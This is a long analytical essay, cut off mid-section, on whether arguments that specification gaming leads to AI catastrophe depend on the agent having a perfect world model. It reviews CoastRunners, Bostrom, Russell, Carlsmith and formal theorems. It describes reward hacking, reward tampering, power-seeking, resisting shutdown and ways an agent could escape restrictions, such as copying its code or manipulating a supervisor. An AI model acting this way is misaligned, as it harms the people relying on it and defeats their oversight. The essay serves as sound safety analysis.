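# Does the perfect-world-model assumption matter to specification-gaming arguments about advanced AI?

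## Specification gaming, world models and the assumption in question

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the literal terms of its objective while defeating the purpose behind them. Many researchers call much the same thing reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student who is marked only on correct answers, so copies a classmate's homework and learns nothing. One family of arguments about advanced AI concludes that this behaviour will lead to catastrophe, meaning irreversible harm on the scale of human disempowerment or extinction. According to these arguments, a capable enough system with a slightly wrong objective will find a way to satisfy it that nobody wanted and nobody can reverse.

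Some versions of the argument, and several of the theorems behind it, assume that the AI has an exact model of how the world responds to its actions. No real system has one. The assumption might be a harmless simplification, or the conclusion might depend on it, and this may differ between steps of the argument.

### The boat race

The most familiar case is an agent (a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) that the AI company OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people who play the game try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but it awards points only for hitting targets on the way. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it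 caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and had put the game into an internal benchmark on that basis. (Krakovna and colleagues later described the points as a shaping reward, a bonus that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's own account they were simply the game's score, so the researchers had inherited the flaw and not written it.)

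The agent learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns more numerical reward becomes more frequent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, describes how the same problem could arise with a household robot. The owner wants everything put back where it belongs, but the robot's reward depends on how little clutter is visible, so it pushes things under the table.

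### Policies, objectives and world models

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for what the agent does in each situation. The designers want a policy that does well on their true objective, which is whatever they want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The agent instead pursues a proxy objective, the goal or score it actually has. In CoastRunners, the proxy is the points total, and the true objective is something like finishing fast, ahead of the others, with the boat intact.

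Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* concentrates on proxies that leave out some of the features that matter, as a count of publications leaves out originality. A proxy can also go wrong by including all the right features but weighing them badly, or by measuring something else that usually goes along with the goal. The boat's score seems to be a proxy of the last kind, since a boat that races normally will pass many targets. In all these cases, the objective itself is misspecified.

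An agent can also learn a wrong goal from a correct specification, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin, but learns to head for the end of the level because reaching the end and collecting the coin went together during training. Goal misgeneralisation matters for AI risk generally, but specification-gaming arguments start from an objective that was wrong as given.

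A world model is whatever in an agent predicts the consequences of its actions. It may be an explicit simulator that the agent runs before acting, or it may be expectations spread through a neural network. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the standard mathematical version, a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less, so it depends on both the reward function and the transition model. An agent that ranks policies by their value can therefore go wrong if either its objective or its predictions are wrong.

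The boat agent did not need much of a world model. It practised in the game itself, so it could learn from the results of each manoeuvre and did not have to work out in advance that targets reappear. An agent that gets only one attempt at a task has to rely much more on prediction.

### What "perfect" means, and four ways to fall short

A perfect world model gives the correct probability of every outcome of every available plan. For example, an agent with a perfect model of a fair coin knows that heads and tails are equally likely, but it can't predict the next toss.

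Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the assumption in a clear form in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their environment assigns each policy a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent does not know this environment at the start, but it knows the true one by the time it acts, and it carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The researchers interpret this as a description of a very capable agent. Neth points out that another influential model, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, contains no uncertainty.

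Perfect knowledge of the world does not correct a misspecified objective. An agent with a perfect world model can predict exactly how much its designers will dislike an outcome, but this does not change its choice unless their dislike affects the proxy it optimizes.

Perfection is also a much stronger condition than calibration. An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies with which things happen. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, is calibrated but knows very little about whether it will rain tomorrow.

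Real systems can fall short of perfection in at least four ways. Some imaginary variants of the boat race show the differences.

- The agent may have wrong probabilities. It knows that targets reappear but overestimates how long they take, so circling looks less profitable than it is. More experience usually shrinks an error like this.
- It may lack a variable or a hypothesis. Nothing in its model allows a target to come back at all. This is a misspecified model, one whose set of hypotheses does not contain the truth, and no amount of data will make the agent's beliefs correct.
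- It may have too little computation to use what it knows. The agent has the complete rules of the game, from which the value of the lagoon follows, but there are far too many possible routes to check and it stops searching before it reaches that one.
- It may be mistaken about which situation it is in. Its predictions are accurate for the real race, and it is in a practice mode where the rules differ. For an AI system the important version of this mistake is taking a test for the real world, or the real world for a test.

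Human designers can also have the facts without having worked out what follows from them. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish a designer's ignorance of the facts from the uncertainty that remains when the designer could in principle write everything down but has not yet put in the time and effort. An agent with a good world model but little compute is in a similar position.

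These failings affect specification gaming in different ways. An agent that searches too little will tend to miss loopholes. An agent with wrong probabilities may miss a real loophole or pursue one that does not exist.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument from cases like the circling boat to catastrophe depends on three separate claims: that gaming happens, that its harm grows with capability, and that the harm becomes catastrophic. These claims may require the agent to have quite different amounts of knowledge.

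Few dispute that specification gaming happens. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020, and Dharna and colleagues report that it persists in systems built on today's large models. All of the agents in these collections had imperfect knowledge of their surroundings, so gaming itself does not require a perfect world model.

The claim that harm grows with capability is harder to establish. Krakovna and colleagues give the basic reason for believing it. When the specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. But finding more loopholes does not necessarily mean doing more harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish two forms of the adage that a measure ceases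 to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Under the weak form, pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal; under the strong form, it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur, with long tails favouring the strong form.

The growth also need not be gradual. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adopts a list of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which are especially relevant here. In the regressional case, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, as height does with skill at basketball. In the extremal case, behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up, often with little or no warning. If most of the danger is extremal, the record of weak agents is a poor guide to strong ones. That would be as much a problem for people who find the record reassuring as for people who extrapolate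 from it.

The boat hurt nobody. Marklund and colleagues, who think the danger of catastrophe is real, accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they start with a baseline, the value that people would get if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, so its performance is detrimental but not catastrophic. They therefore add a second, typically far lower reference point, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it drops from the baseline towards that point, because it has undone more of what made the world good for people.

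*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) distinguishes the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction from a quantitative one, which would be an estimate of how much optimisation that takes. Someone could accept the first hypothesis and still doubt that any agent with ordinary errors in its world model would come near that extreme. The paper also explains that the CoastRunners boat race cannot settle the matter, because a crash in the game could at most represent the captain's death, and no outcome in it could represent human extinction.

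### Two plans

A small example shows how an agent's knowledge affects its choice of plan. Suppose the agent has two plans. Plan A does the task as intended and scores 10 on both the proxy and the true objective. Plan B games the proxy. If it works, it scores 50 on the proxy and −100 on the true objective. If it fails, it scores 0 on the proxy and −20 on the true objective, because even a failed attempt breaks things.

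Let *q* be the chance of success that the agent's world model assigns to plan B. The agent expects a proxy score of 50*q* from B and a certain 10 from A, so it picks B whenever *q* exceeds 0.2. The plans' true values don't affect that choice. The expected true value of B to the designers is −100*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or −20 − 80*p*, where *p* is B's real chance of success.

| Real chance that B works | Chance the agent assigns | Agent's choice | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
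|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | B | 45 | −92 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | B | 45 | −92 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | A | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | B | 2.5 | −24 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | A | 10 | 10 |

When the real chance is 0.9, an agent that puts it at 0.3 is badly wrong but acts exactly as an agent with perfect knowledge would, as does an agent with any other belief above 0.2. The designers lose 92 in each case. An agent that puts the chance at 0.1 does the job properly, so its error protects the designers. Whether the belief falls above or below 0.2 matters more than the size of the error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* similarly treats a world model's safety as a matter of whether the model preserves the ranking of policies, rather than how accurate its predictions are.

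When the real chance is 0.05 and the agent puts it at 0.5, it tries plan B and usually fails visibly. The expected true value is −24, which is bad but much better than −92. The agent also does worse by its own measure, getting 2.5 points on average instead of the 10 it would have got from plan A. Researchers call this model exploitation, meaning that the agent prefers a policy because of an error in its world model, even though the other policy would do better in the real world. The designers get a warning in 19 cases out of 20, but whether that helps depends on how they respond. If they leave the agent as it is, and it neither learns from its failures nor stops trying, fourteen independent attempts are enough to make at least one success more likely than not.

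The threshold of 0.2 depends on the payoffs. If a successful plan B scored 1,000 on the proxy, the agent would try it whenever it believed the chance of success was above 1 percent, so very rough knowledge would be enough. If instead supervisors caught failed attempts and took away 40 points for each, the agent would try plan B only if it believed the chance of success was above about 56 percent.

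The example also assumes that the agent already has plan B in mind. An agent with too little computation may never come up with B, and an agent whose model lacks the relevant variables may be unable to represent it. In either case the agent chooses A without comparing it with B, however likely B actually is to succeed.

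## What the arguments for catastrophe say about the agent's knowledge

The best-known arguments for catastrophe involve different harmful plans, and an agent must know more to choose some of these plans than others. Most of the arguments assume an agent that knows a great deal, but only a few require it to know everything.

### Literal solutions and extreme values

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a goal in a way that defeats the intentions of the people who set it. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate it with an AI whose task is to maximise the number of smiling humans. The AI notices that microscopic pictures of smiling humans would satisfy its specification even better, so it fills the solar system with them. The pictures would be harmless in themselves, but the best way to make so many might be to dismantle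 large parts of the Earth.

This AI has to notice that its specification counts a picture as a person, and it has to know how to take a planet apart. Taking a planet apart is far beyond human engineering, but the AI could do it without knowing the correct probability of every outcome of every plan. Bostrom also defines superintelligence by comparison with humans. As Carlsmith (2021) reports in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Bostrom means an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually all domains of interest, and such an intellect could still be wrong about many things. Bostrom lists better cognition among the goals that help an agent achieve almost any other goal. An agent that knew everything and could compute everything would have no use for better cognition, so he must have had limited agents in mind. The stories simplify by letting the plan succeed, but an AI that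 merely thought the pictures worth attempting would also start making them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a more general mechanism in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He writes that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

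The reason is usually competition for resources. Suppose a program that runs a factory divides a fixed budget *B* between production and air filters, and its objective counts only output. If it spends *y* on filters, output is *f*(*B* − *y*). As long as *f* keeps rising with spending, the best choice is *y* = 0, and the neighbours get no clean air. The program could overestimate the output from each pound tenfold and still make the same choice. But if it wrongly believed that output stops rising after the first half of the budget, it would have no reason to take the other half away from the filters. So it has to be right that more spending raises output across the whole budget, but it can be badly wrong about how much.

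In real cases, an agent that pushes a variable to an extreme will often leave the range in which it has any experience, and its predictions are least reliable there. Some of its extreme plans will fail, though a failed plan may still do damage.

AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments about the future of AI, quotes Russell's passage alongside his two premises. The first is that the objective may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. The second is that any "sufficiently capable" system will prefer to keep itself in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because these help with its task. Russell does not specify how capable is sufficient, but a system that wants more computing power presumably has less than it could use. You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell* reports that he also defines intelligence relative to what the agent has perceived,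 so an agent can be highly intelligent in this sense and have seen only a small part of the world.

### Carlsmith's "reasonable accuracy"

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is much more explicit about the agent's knowledge. He argues from six premises that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He first put the probability of this at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent.

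The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They use models of the world to make and carry out plans. And they have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness: their models represent with "reasonable accuracy" the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. As a rough guide, a strategically aware system could predict the effects of resisting shutdown or getting more computing power about as well as a person could. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does not qualify because it models only the game. A language model with a much broader model of the world would qualify only if it used that model to make plans.

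This requirement is modest because the agent has to recognise only that power would help. Carlsmith expects a system to seek power by default if it plans in pursuit of a flawed objective, if power would in fact promote that objective, and if the system's models put it in a position to see this. He contrasts such a system with an AI that manages an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objective, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. The grid AI could do a lot of harm, but the harm is limited because the AI doesn't try to break into other computers to improve its calculations or resist when people take the grid away from it.

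Recognising that power would help is much easier than getting it. Carlsmith observes that most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An agent needs very little knowledge to pick up the cheque but a lot to found the company. A takeover could resemble either, depending on how well people defend themselves. Carlsmith leaves this to separate premises about whether attempts to seek power would go far enough to disempower everyone. Succeeding at that could require a much more accurate world model than recognising that power would help.

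Carlsmith also considers and sets aside a version of the argument that would require perfection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that an advanced AI should remain safe even if it suddenly knew all facts and could bring about any outcome it chose. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single answer to what he, the Coca-Cola company or his mother's dog would do if all-powerful. His argument depends instead on how the system, with the capabilities it actually has, responds to the situations it could meet.

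Carlsmith identifies a remaining weak point himself. "Strategic awareness" comes in degrees, so someone could show that a system has a weak form of it and then make predictions about its behaviour that only a strong form would justify. Training might also produce a system that never considers plans for gaining power, even though its models imply that they would work. Such a system would be like the agent that never thinks of plan B, except that the missing plan follows from what it already knows. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but calls it "a delicate dance", since the agent would have to ignore such plans consistently while planning well in every other respect.

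### Plans that are good enough

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assumes that an agent has incomplete knowledge. According to the paper, knowledge of how the world works is "rarely fully available from the start", so an agent has to learn and explore. The agent also doesn't need the best plan, because several plans will usually be good enough.

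The paper's account of misspecification depends more on the designers' limits than on the agent's knowledge. A foolproof specification might have to list exponentially many unacceptable behaviours, more than anyone could write down. An AI given the goal of reducing the prevalence of deadly diseases might conclude that eliminating all life would do it best. The paper compares such systems to companies that employ large teams of lawyers to avoid tax legally. The lawyers can find a gap that the legislators missed without knowing the consequences of every possible arrangement, and they can spend far longer looking for it than the legislators spent on the clause.

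Reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward, requires much more understanding. The paper's analogy is a bear cub that learns tricks for fish and, once fully grown, realises that it can take the fish out of the trainer's hands. An AI would have to work out that its rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, that it could overwrite them, and that it should stop people from switching it off afterwards. It would probably have to do this without practice, because people watch for tampering during training. According to the paper, this would take an advanced understanding of computing and machine learning, but AI companies are deliberately trying to build systems with such skills.

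The argument then moves from good plans to optimal ones. The paper cites a result by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term expected reward tampers with the reward. But if many plans are good enough, an agent might settle for one of them instead of the optimal policy. The paper bridges this gap with the judgement that an agent with enough intelligence and enough ways to act would plausibly tamper. The agent need not be sure of success. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might act on a plan that it thinks will probably fail, because waiting would be worse.

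The paper bases its argument about capability on Goodhart's law, under which optimising a proxy improves the true objective at first but makes it worse past some point. It concludes that misalignment becomes both more likely and more severe as capability increases, although it does not estimate where the turning point lies. It also proposes that the AI should track its uncertainty about the world, including human intentions, and act conservatively because of it. This remedy relies on the AI's knowledge being imperfect. An equally uncertain agent that simply maximised expected reward would not have this protection.

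### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Kovarik and colleagues examine the extreme case of this process. The weak version of what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. Trivial goals, such as shutting down immediately, are exceptions. A quantitative version would specify how much optimisation this takes for each goal.

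It is easy to slide from the weak version to the claim that powerful AI will kill everyone, but the second does not follow from the first. Let *O*(*G*) be the smallest amount of optimisation at which pursuing goal *G* leads to extinction. The weak version implies that *O*(*G*) is finite for virtually every *G*. It gives no hint of how large the number is. It doesn't even imply that some single level of optimisation is dangerous for all goals, because the order of the quantifiers matters:

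- for every goal there is a dangerous level of optimisation;
- there is a level of optimisation that is dangerous for every goal.

If people could keep improving their specifications, *O*(*G*) might rise without limit from one goal to the next, in which case the first statement would be true and the second false. If *O*(*G*) has a largest value, the second statement is also true, but that value is the one for the goal that is hardest to turn into a disaster. Someone about to deploy a system needs to know *O*(*G*) for that system's goal, and whether the system can reach that value.

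A useful quantitative version of these arguments would probably need more than one threshold: the point where further optimisation starts to make things worse, the point where people are worse off than with no optimisation at all, and the point where they are extinct. If the gap between the first and last is wide, people can see the damage, correct the goal and try again, but a narrow gap may not leave them time to do so.

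People with quite different views of AI risk can therefore accept the weak version, and *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts on the subject, points out that even a sceptic can. Kovarik and colleagues assume agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, but take no position on whether such agents are realistic or whether the law is true.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives one quantitative answer. It models each option's proxy score as its true value plus an independent error, and the answer depends on the tails, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result. If huge errors are rare enough, selecting for the highest score as hard as possible is safe. If they are not, an option with an enormous score most likely owes it to an enormous error. This result requires no assumption about the agent's foresight. But the model mainly explains why heavy optimisation stops helping. An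 option with a large error and an ordinary true value is a disappointment, and showing that it would lead to extinction would take further argument.

Kovarik and colleagues set out a representative argument for the weak version in four steps, which require very different amounts of knowledge from the agent. The first step, that people will specify their values imperfectly, requires none. The second is that a misspecified goal gives the agent an incentive to disrupt the environment, since it can take almost anything apart for resources. For this, the agent only needs to know that resources are useful. The third is that disruption on a large enough scale kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. The agent needn't know that they do. It would have to understand people only if it wiped them out in advance to prevent them from objecting.

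The fourth step is that restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful agent, and most of the knowledge in the argument is needed here. The paper's example is a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could rub out the chalk, build a helper that the order doesn't cover, copy its code to a nearby computer, or win over a human accomplice. It might also discover an unknown way to manipulate the human mind and make its supervisor withdraw the order. Rubbing out chalk requires almost no knowledge, but taking control of someone's mind might require a science that doesn't exist yet. That difference doesn't matter under arbitrarily powerful optimisation, because every method is available. Whether a restriction holds a real agent depends on how good the restriction is and on what the agent knows that the restriction's designers don't.

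### The perfect optimiser and the black-hole bomb

In *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, Fodor (2020) criticised the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that the present century carries unprecedented existential risk. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, with unaligned AI contributing about ten percentage points. In the discussion of the review, two people who both took the danger from AI seriously disagreed about whether an argument from perfect optimisers was any good.

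The defender of the argument claimed that if developers trained a perfect optimiser in the real world on a fixed specification, an existential catastrophe would almost certainly follow. A fixed specification here meant an objective plugged into a hard-coded optimisation algorithm, not an instruction to a system with enough common sense to interpret it. The defender was arguing that developers need a better reason to feel safe than the imperfection of their optimisers, because optimisers keep improving. The claim was not a forecast, since people might well change how they build AI.

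The critic agreed that perfect optimisers would be pathological but thought this had little to do with any system that people will build. The critic compared the argument to opposing bigger bombs because a large enough bomb would collapse into a black hole and destroy the Earth, which may be true but is not the reason to worry about bombs. The critic worried mainly about goal misgeneralisation rather than a flawed specification.

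The defender accepted the comparison and drew the opposite conclusion. If people knew that a big enough bomb would destroy the Earth but didn't know how big, they would have a good reason to stop building bigger bombs until they found out. The defender was also willing to make all the same claims about optimisation that was significantly better than human rather than perfect.

The critic replied that such optimisation already exists. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, routinely finds neural networks that perform well in a training environment, which no human can do by writing one down. But the critic argued that even a many times better version of gradient descent, run on CIFAR, a standard collection of small labelled images, would not produce a malicious superintelligence, because it would memorise the images long before that. If tampering with its score took a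 few dozen steps, it would never find them, because nothing in the images contains the concept of tampering. A dangerous system would also need a lot of information about the world, and perhaps a lot of interaction with it. The critic thought the argument had to be about where these come from.

The defender answered that "optimisation" had meant something closer to intelligence, the ability to pursue goals more effectively than humans do. That ability could come from gradient descent, a hand-written planner or a goal-directed process that emerges inside a network. The defender considered image classifiers less worrying because they can do so little and because nobody has much economic reason to make one superintelligent.

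They also disagreed about what such an argument can achieve without probabilities. The critic pointed out that everyone will die if humanity forgets to eat, but that nobody needs to act on this. The defender replied that people already know how to eat, but nobody yet knows how to give a very capable optimiser a safe objective.

### Optimising perfectly and knowing perfectly

Much of this disagreement comes from treating perfect optimisation and perfect knowledge as the same thing. A perfect optimiser finds the policy that scores highest on its proxy reward, according to its model of the world. It has perfect knowledge only if that model is correct. If the model is poor, the optimiser is prone to model exploitation, which means choosing a plan that the model overrates. This becomes more likely as it compares more plans. An agent with a perfect model and little computation has accurate knowledge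 but may fail to find the highest-scoring policy.

The defender's original claim included the words "in the real world", which imply that the agent knows how the world works. An ideal training process that tried every possible policy and kept the one with the best actual results would not need a world model, because it would observe the outcomes directly. If a catastrophic policy scored highest, the process would select it. But no real process can try every policy, and nobody can run thousands of takeovers to see which earns the most reward. A real agent has to predict how such a plan would turn out, using what it has learned elsewhere.

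So the critic was right that information has to come from somewhere. This is less reassuring than the image example makes it seem, because developers give their most capable systems much more than small labelled pictures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that developers train these systems on almost all available sources of written text, along with images and video, and let them use external tools. These sources contain a great deal about computers, institutions and people.

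The defender's revised claim, about optimisation significantly better than human, does not require perfect knowledge, but it does require a lot, since an agent that knew little about the world could not outdo people at achieving goals in it. But the revision removes the reason for saying "almost certainly". A perfect optimiser that compares real outcomes is sure to find and select the highest-scoring policy. A merely superhuman agent has to think of that policy, rate it above safer ones, and carry it out against opposition. How likely it is to do all this depends on the agent and its circumstances, and can't be inferred from the case of a perfect optimiser.

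In the table, perfect knowledge or optimisation counts as a premise if the argument fails without it, and as a simplification if it makes the argument easier to state and could be relaxed.

| Argument | What the agent must know | Role of perfection |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: perverse instantiation | Far more than humans in nearly every domain, including how to carry out the literal solution | Simplification: the plan in the story always works |
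| Russell: unconstrained variables | Which way the neglected variables trade off against the objective | Simplification: the system finds the optimum |
| Carlsmith: power-seeking | What power would achieve, about as well as humans do, with better-than-human skill at some powerful tasks | Absent, and explicitly set aside as a test |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*: misspecified goals | Enough to find one good plan through a gap in the specification | Absent |
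| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*: reward tampering | How its reward works and how to keep control of it | Simplification: reasons from the optimal policy |
| Kovarik and colleagues: weak version | Whatever arbitrarily powerful optimisation requires | Premise, about optimisation |
| Kovarik and colleagues: quantitative version | An amount that the estimate would have to supply | Absent |
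| Perfect optimiser with a fixed specification | The real results of every policy, supplied by ideal training | Premise, about both |
| Optimiser significantly better than humans | Enough about the world to outdo people at achieving goals | Absent |

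## Theorems that give the agent exact knowledge

Proving a theorem about a misspecified objective requires specifying what the agent knows, which informal arguments mostly leave vague. In the best-known results, the agent either knows the true environment or behaves as if it did. How much this assumption matters varies considerably between proofs.

### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a policy could get better by one measure and worse by another. Write *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) for the value of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable if the available set contains policies π and π′ such that

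*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but omits the kitchen is unhackable. If one outcome scores higher than another on the proxy, it scores at least 1 higher, and the kitchen can at most cancel that lead and make the two outcomes equally good for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Even a proxy that rewards all three rooms equally can be hackable. It is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the proxy then ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone.

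Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.1 and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that ignores the kitchen scores the first policy 0.1 and the second 0, but their values to the owner are 0.1 and 1.

The main theorem generalises this. If the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that for some policy, every sufficiently small change to it is also available, then two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them values every policy the same. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in those frequencies raises one function's sum and lowers the other's. Considering only policies with close to the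 best proxy score doesn't avoid the result, since that set also contains an open set.

Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues presented a theorem that a finite set always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that at least two policies differ in how often they take the various actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this condition to require that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the first has the higher true reward, any proxy that doesn't rank them equally either ranks them the same way as the true reward, which makes it equivalent, or reverses the ranking, which makes it hackable.

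The theorem takes the values *J*₁ and *J*₂ from the true environment and does not involve an agent that makes predictions. "Optimising" means any search that tends to move towards policies with more proxy reward, including gradient descent. The theorem also places no conditions on how the environment responds to actions, so it applies to a mistaken world model as well as to the real environment. Even if an agent has the wrong transition probabilities, almost every proxy is hackable in its model. But the policies that the proxy and true reward rank in opposite orders may differ between the model and the real environment.

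The theorem therefore needs no perfect world model, but it establishes very little about harm. A pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if the worst reversal loses only a millionth of a point. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition includes reversals nobody need worry about, such as a dishwashing robot passing up a chance to solve climate change. Marklund and colleagues point out that one can't infer from hackability whether the policy an agent ends up with is beneficial or detrimental, let alone catastrophic.

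### A proxy that covers some of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) comes closer to showing harm. It formalizes Russell's point about neglected variables. In its model, the world has *L* attributes that a person values, and more of any attribute is always better. A resource limit forces trade-offs between the attributes, and each has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The robot then gradually changes the world, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

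Their example is a service that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the service starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, and that no attribute can fall below zero.

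| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Near the end | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Best for the proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The robot helps at first, and until the proxy reaches 14, people are no worse off than at the start. All the net harm comes from the last 1 percent of the proxy score.

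Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest level. Their second theorem shows that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, as long as a neglected attribute can fall far enough. This theorem assumes that the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. In other words, no amount of one attribute can indefinitely make up for the loss of another. Skalse and colleagues describe the result as limited to environments with decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost.

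An example with two attributes shows what "eventually" involves. Let the proxy count *x* and ignore *y*, let true utility be *x* + *y*, and let the resource limit be e^*x* + e^*y* ≤ 2. Both attributes start at zero. However low *y* goes, *x* cannot exceed the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If the lowest possible *y* is −10, the robot lowers *y* to −10 and true utility ends at about −9.3. But the robot already has 99.5 percent of the possible proxy score when *y* is at −5, so lowering *y* from −5 to −10 raises the proxy score by only about 0.5 percent.

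The exact knowledge comes from the assumption that the robot reaches the highest possible proxy score. The robot may not need foresight for this. In both examples, it could get there by trying small changes and keeping those that raised the proxy, though it would have to keep detecting smaller and smaller gains. A robot with noisy measurements, or one that stopped at 99 percent of the highest score, would do much less damage in the second example. But a robot that puts no value on *y* has no reason to stop at −5 if it believes that cutting *y* still helps a little, even if it is very wrong about the size of the gain. So the theorem still holds with a rough world model if the model correctly predicts the direction of the effect however low *y* gets, but the guarantee of unlimited harm doesn't hold for an agent that stops at nearly the best score.

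Using the same model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that, in theory, the robot does produce value if the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals according to the current state of the world. In the content example, someone who added both diversity and well-being to the proxy when the attributes were at 5 would have kept true utility at 20. Adding only well-being would have reduced the loss, but the robot would still have cut diversity to zero, and true utility would have ended at about 17.3. Either correction works only if the robot moves slowly enough for people to notice and nothing irreversible happens first.

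### Two baselines and a safety threshold

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues try to prove something about disasters in particular. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. The true reward function *r*\* gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy, r̂, before the agent learns about the environment. The environment ρ\* gives the probability ρ\*(*o*|π) of each outcome *o* under each policy π. The agent then carries out the policy that maximises

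Σ ρ\*(*o*|π) r̂(*o*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. Exact knowledge enters here, because the agent weighs its plans with the true ρ\*. Every plan works exactly as often as the agent expects.

The researchers compare the result with two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy depends on neither the environment nor the true reward. Their example is a randomly initialised neural network controlling a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there. The contemporary value, *V*₀, is the best expected true reward any such policy can achieve. It stands for the designer's situation before deploying any AI, in which performance is useless but benign.

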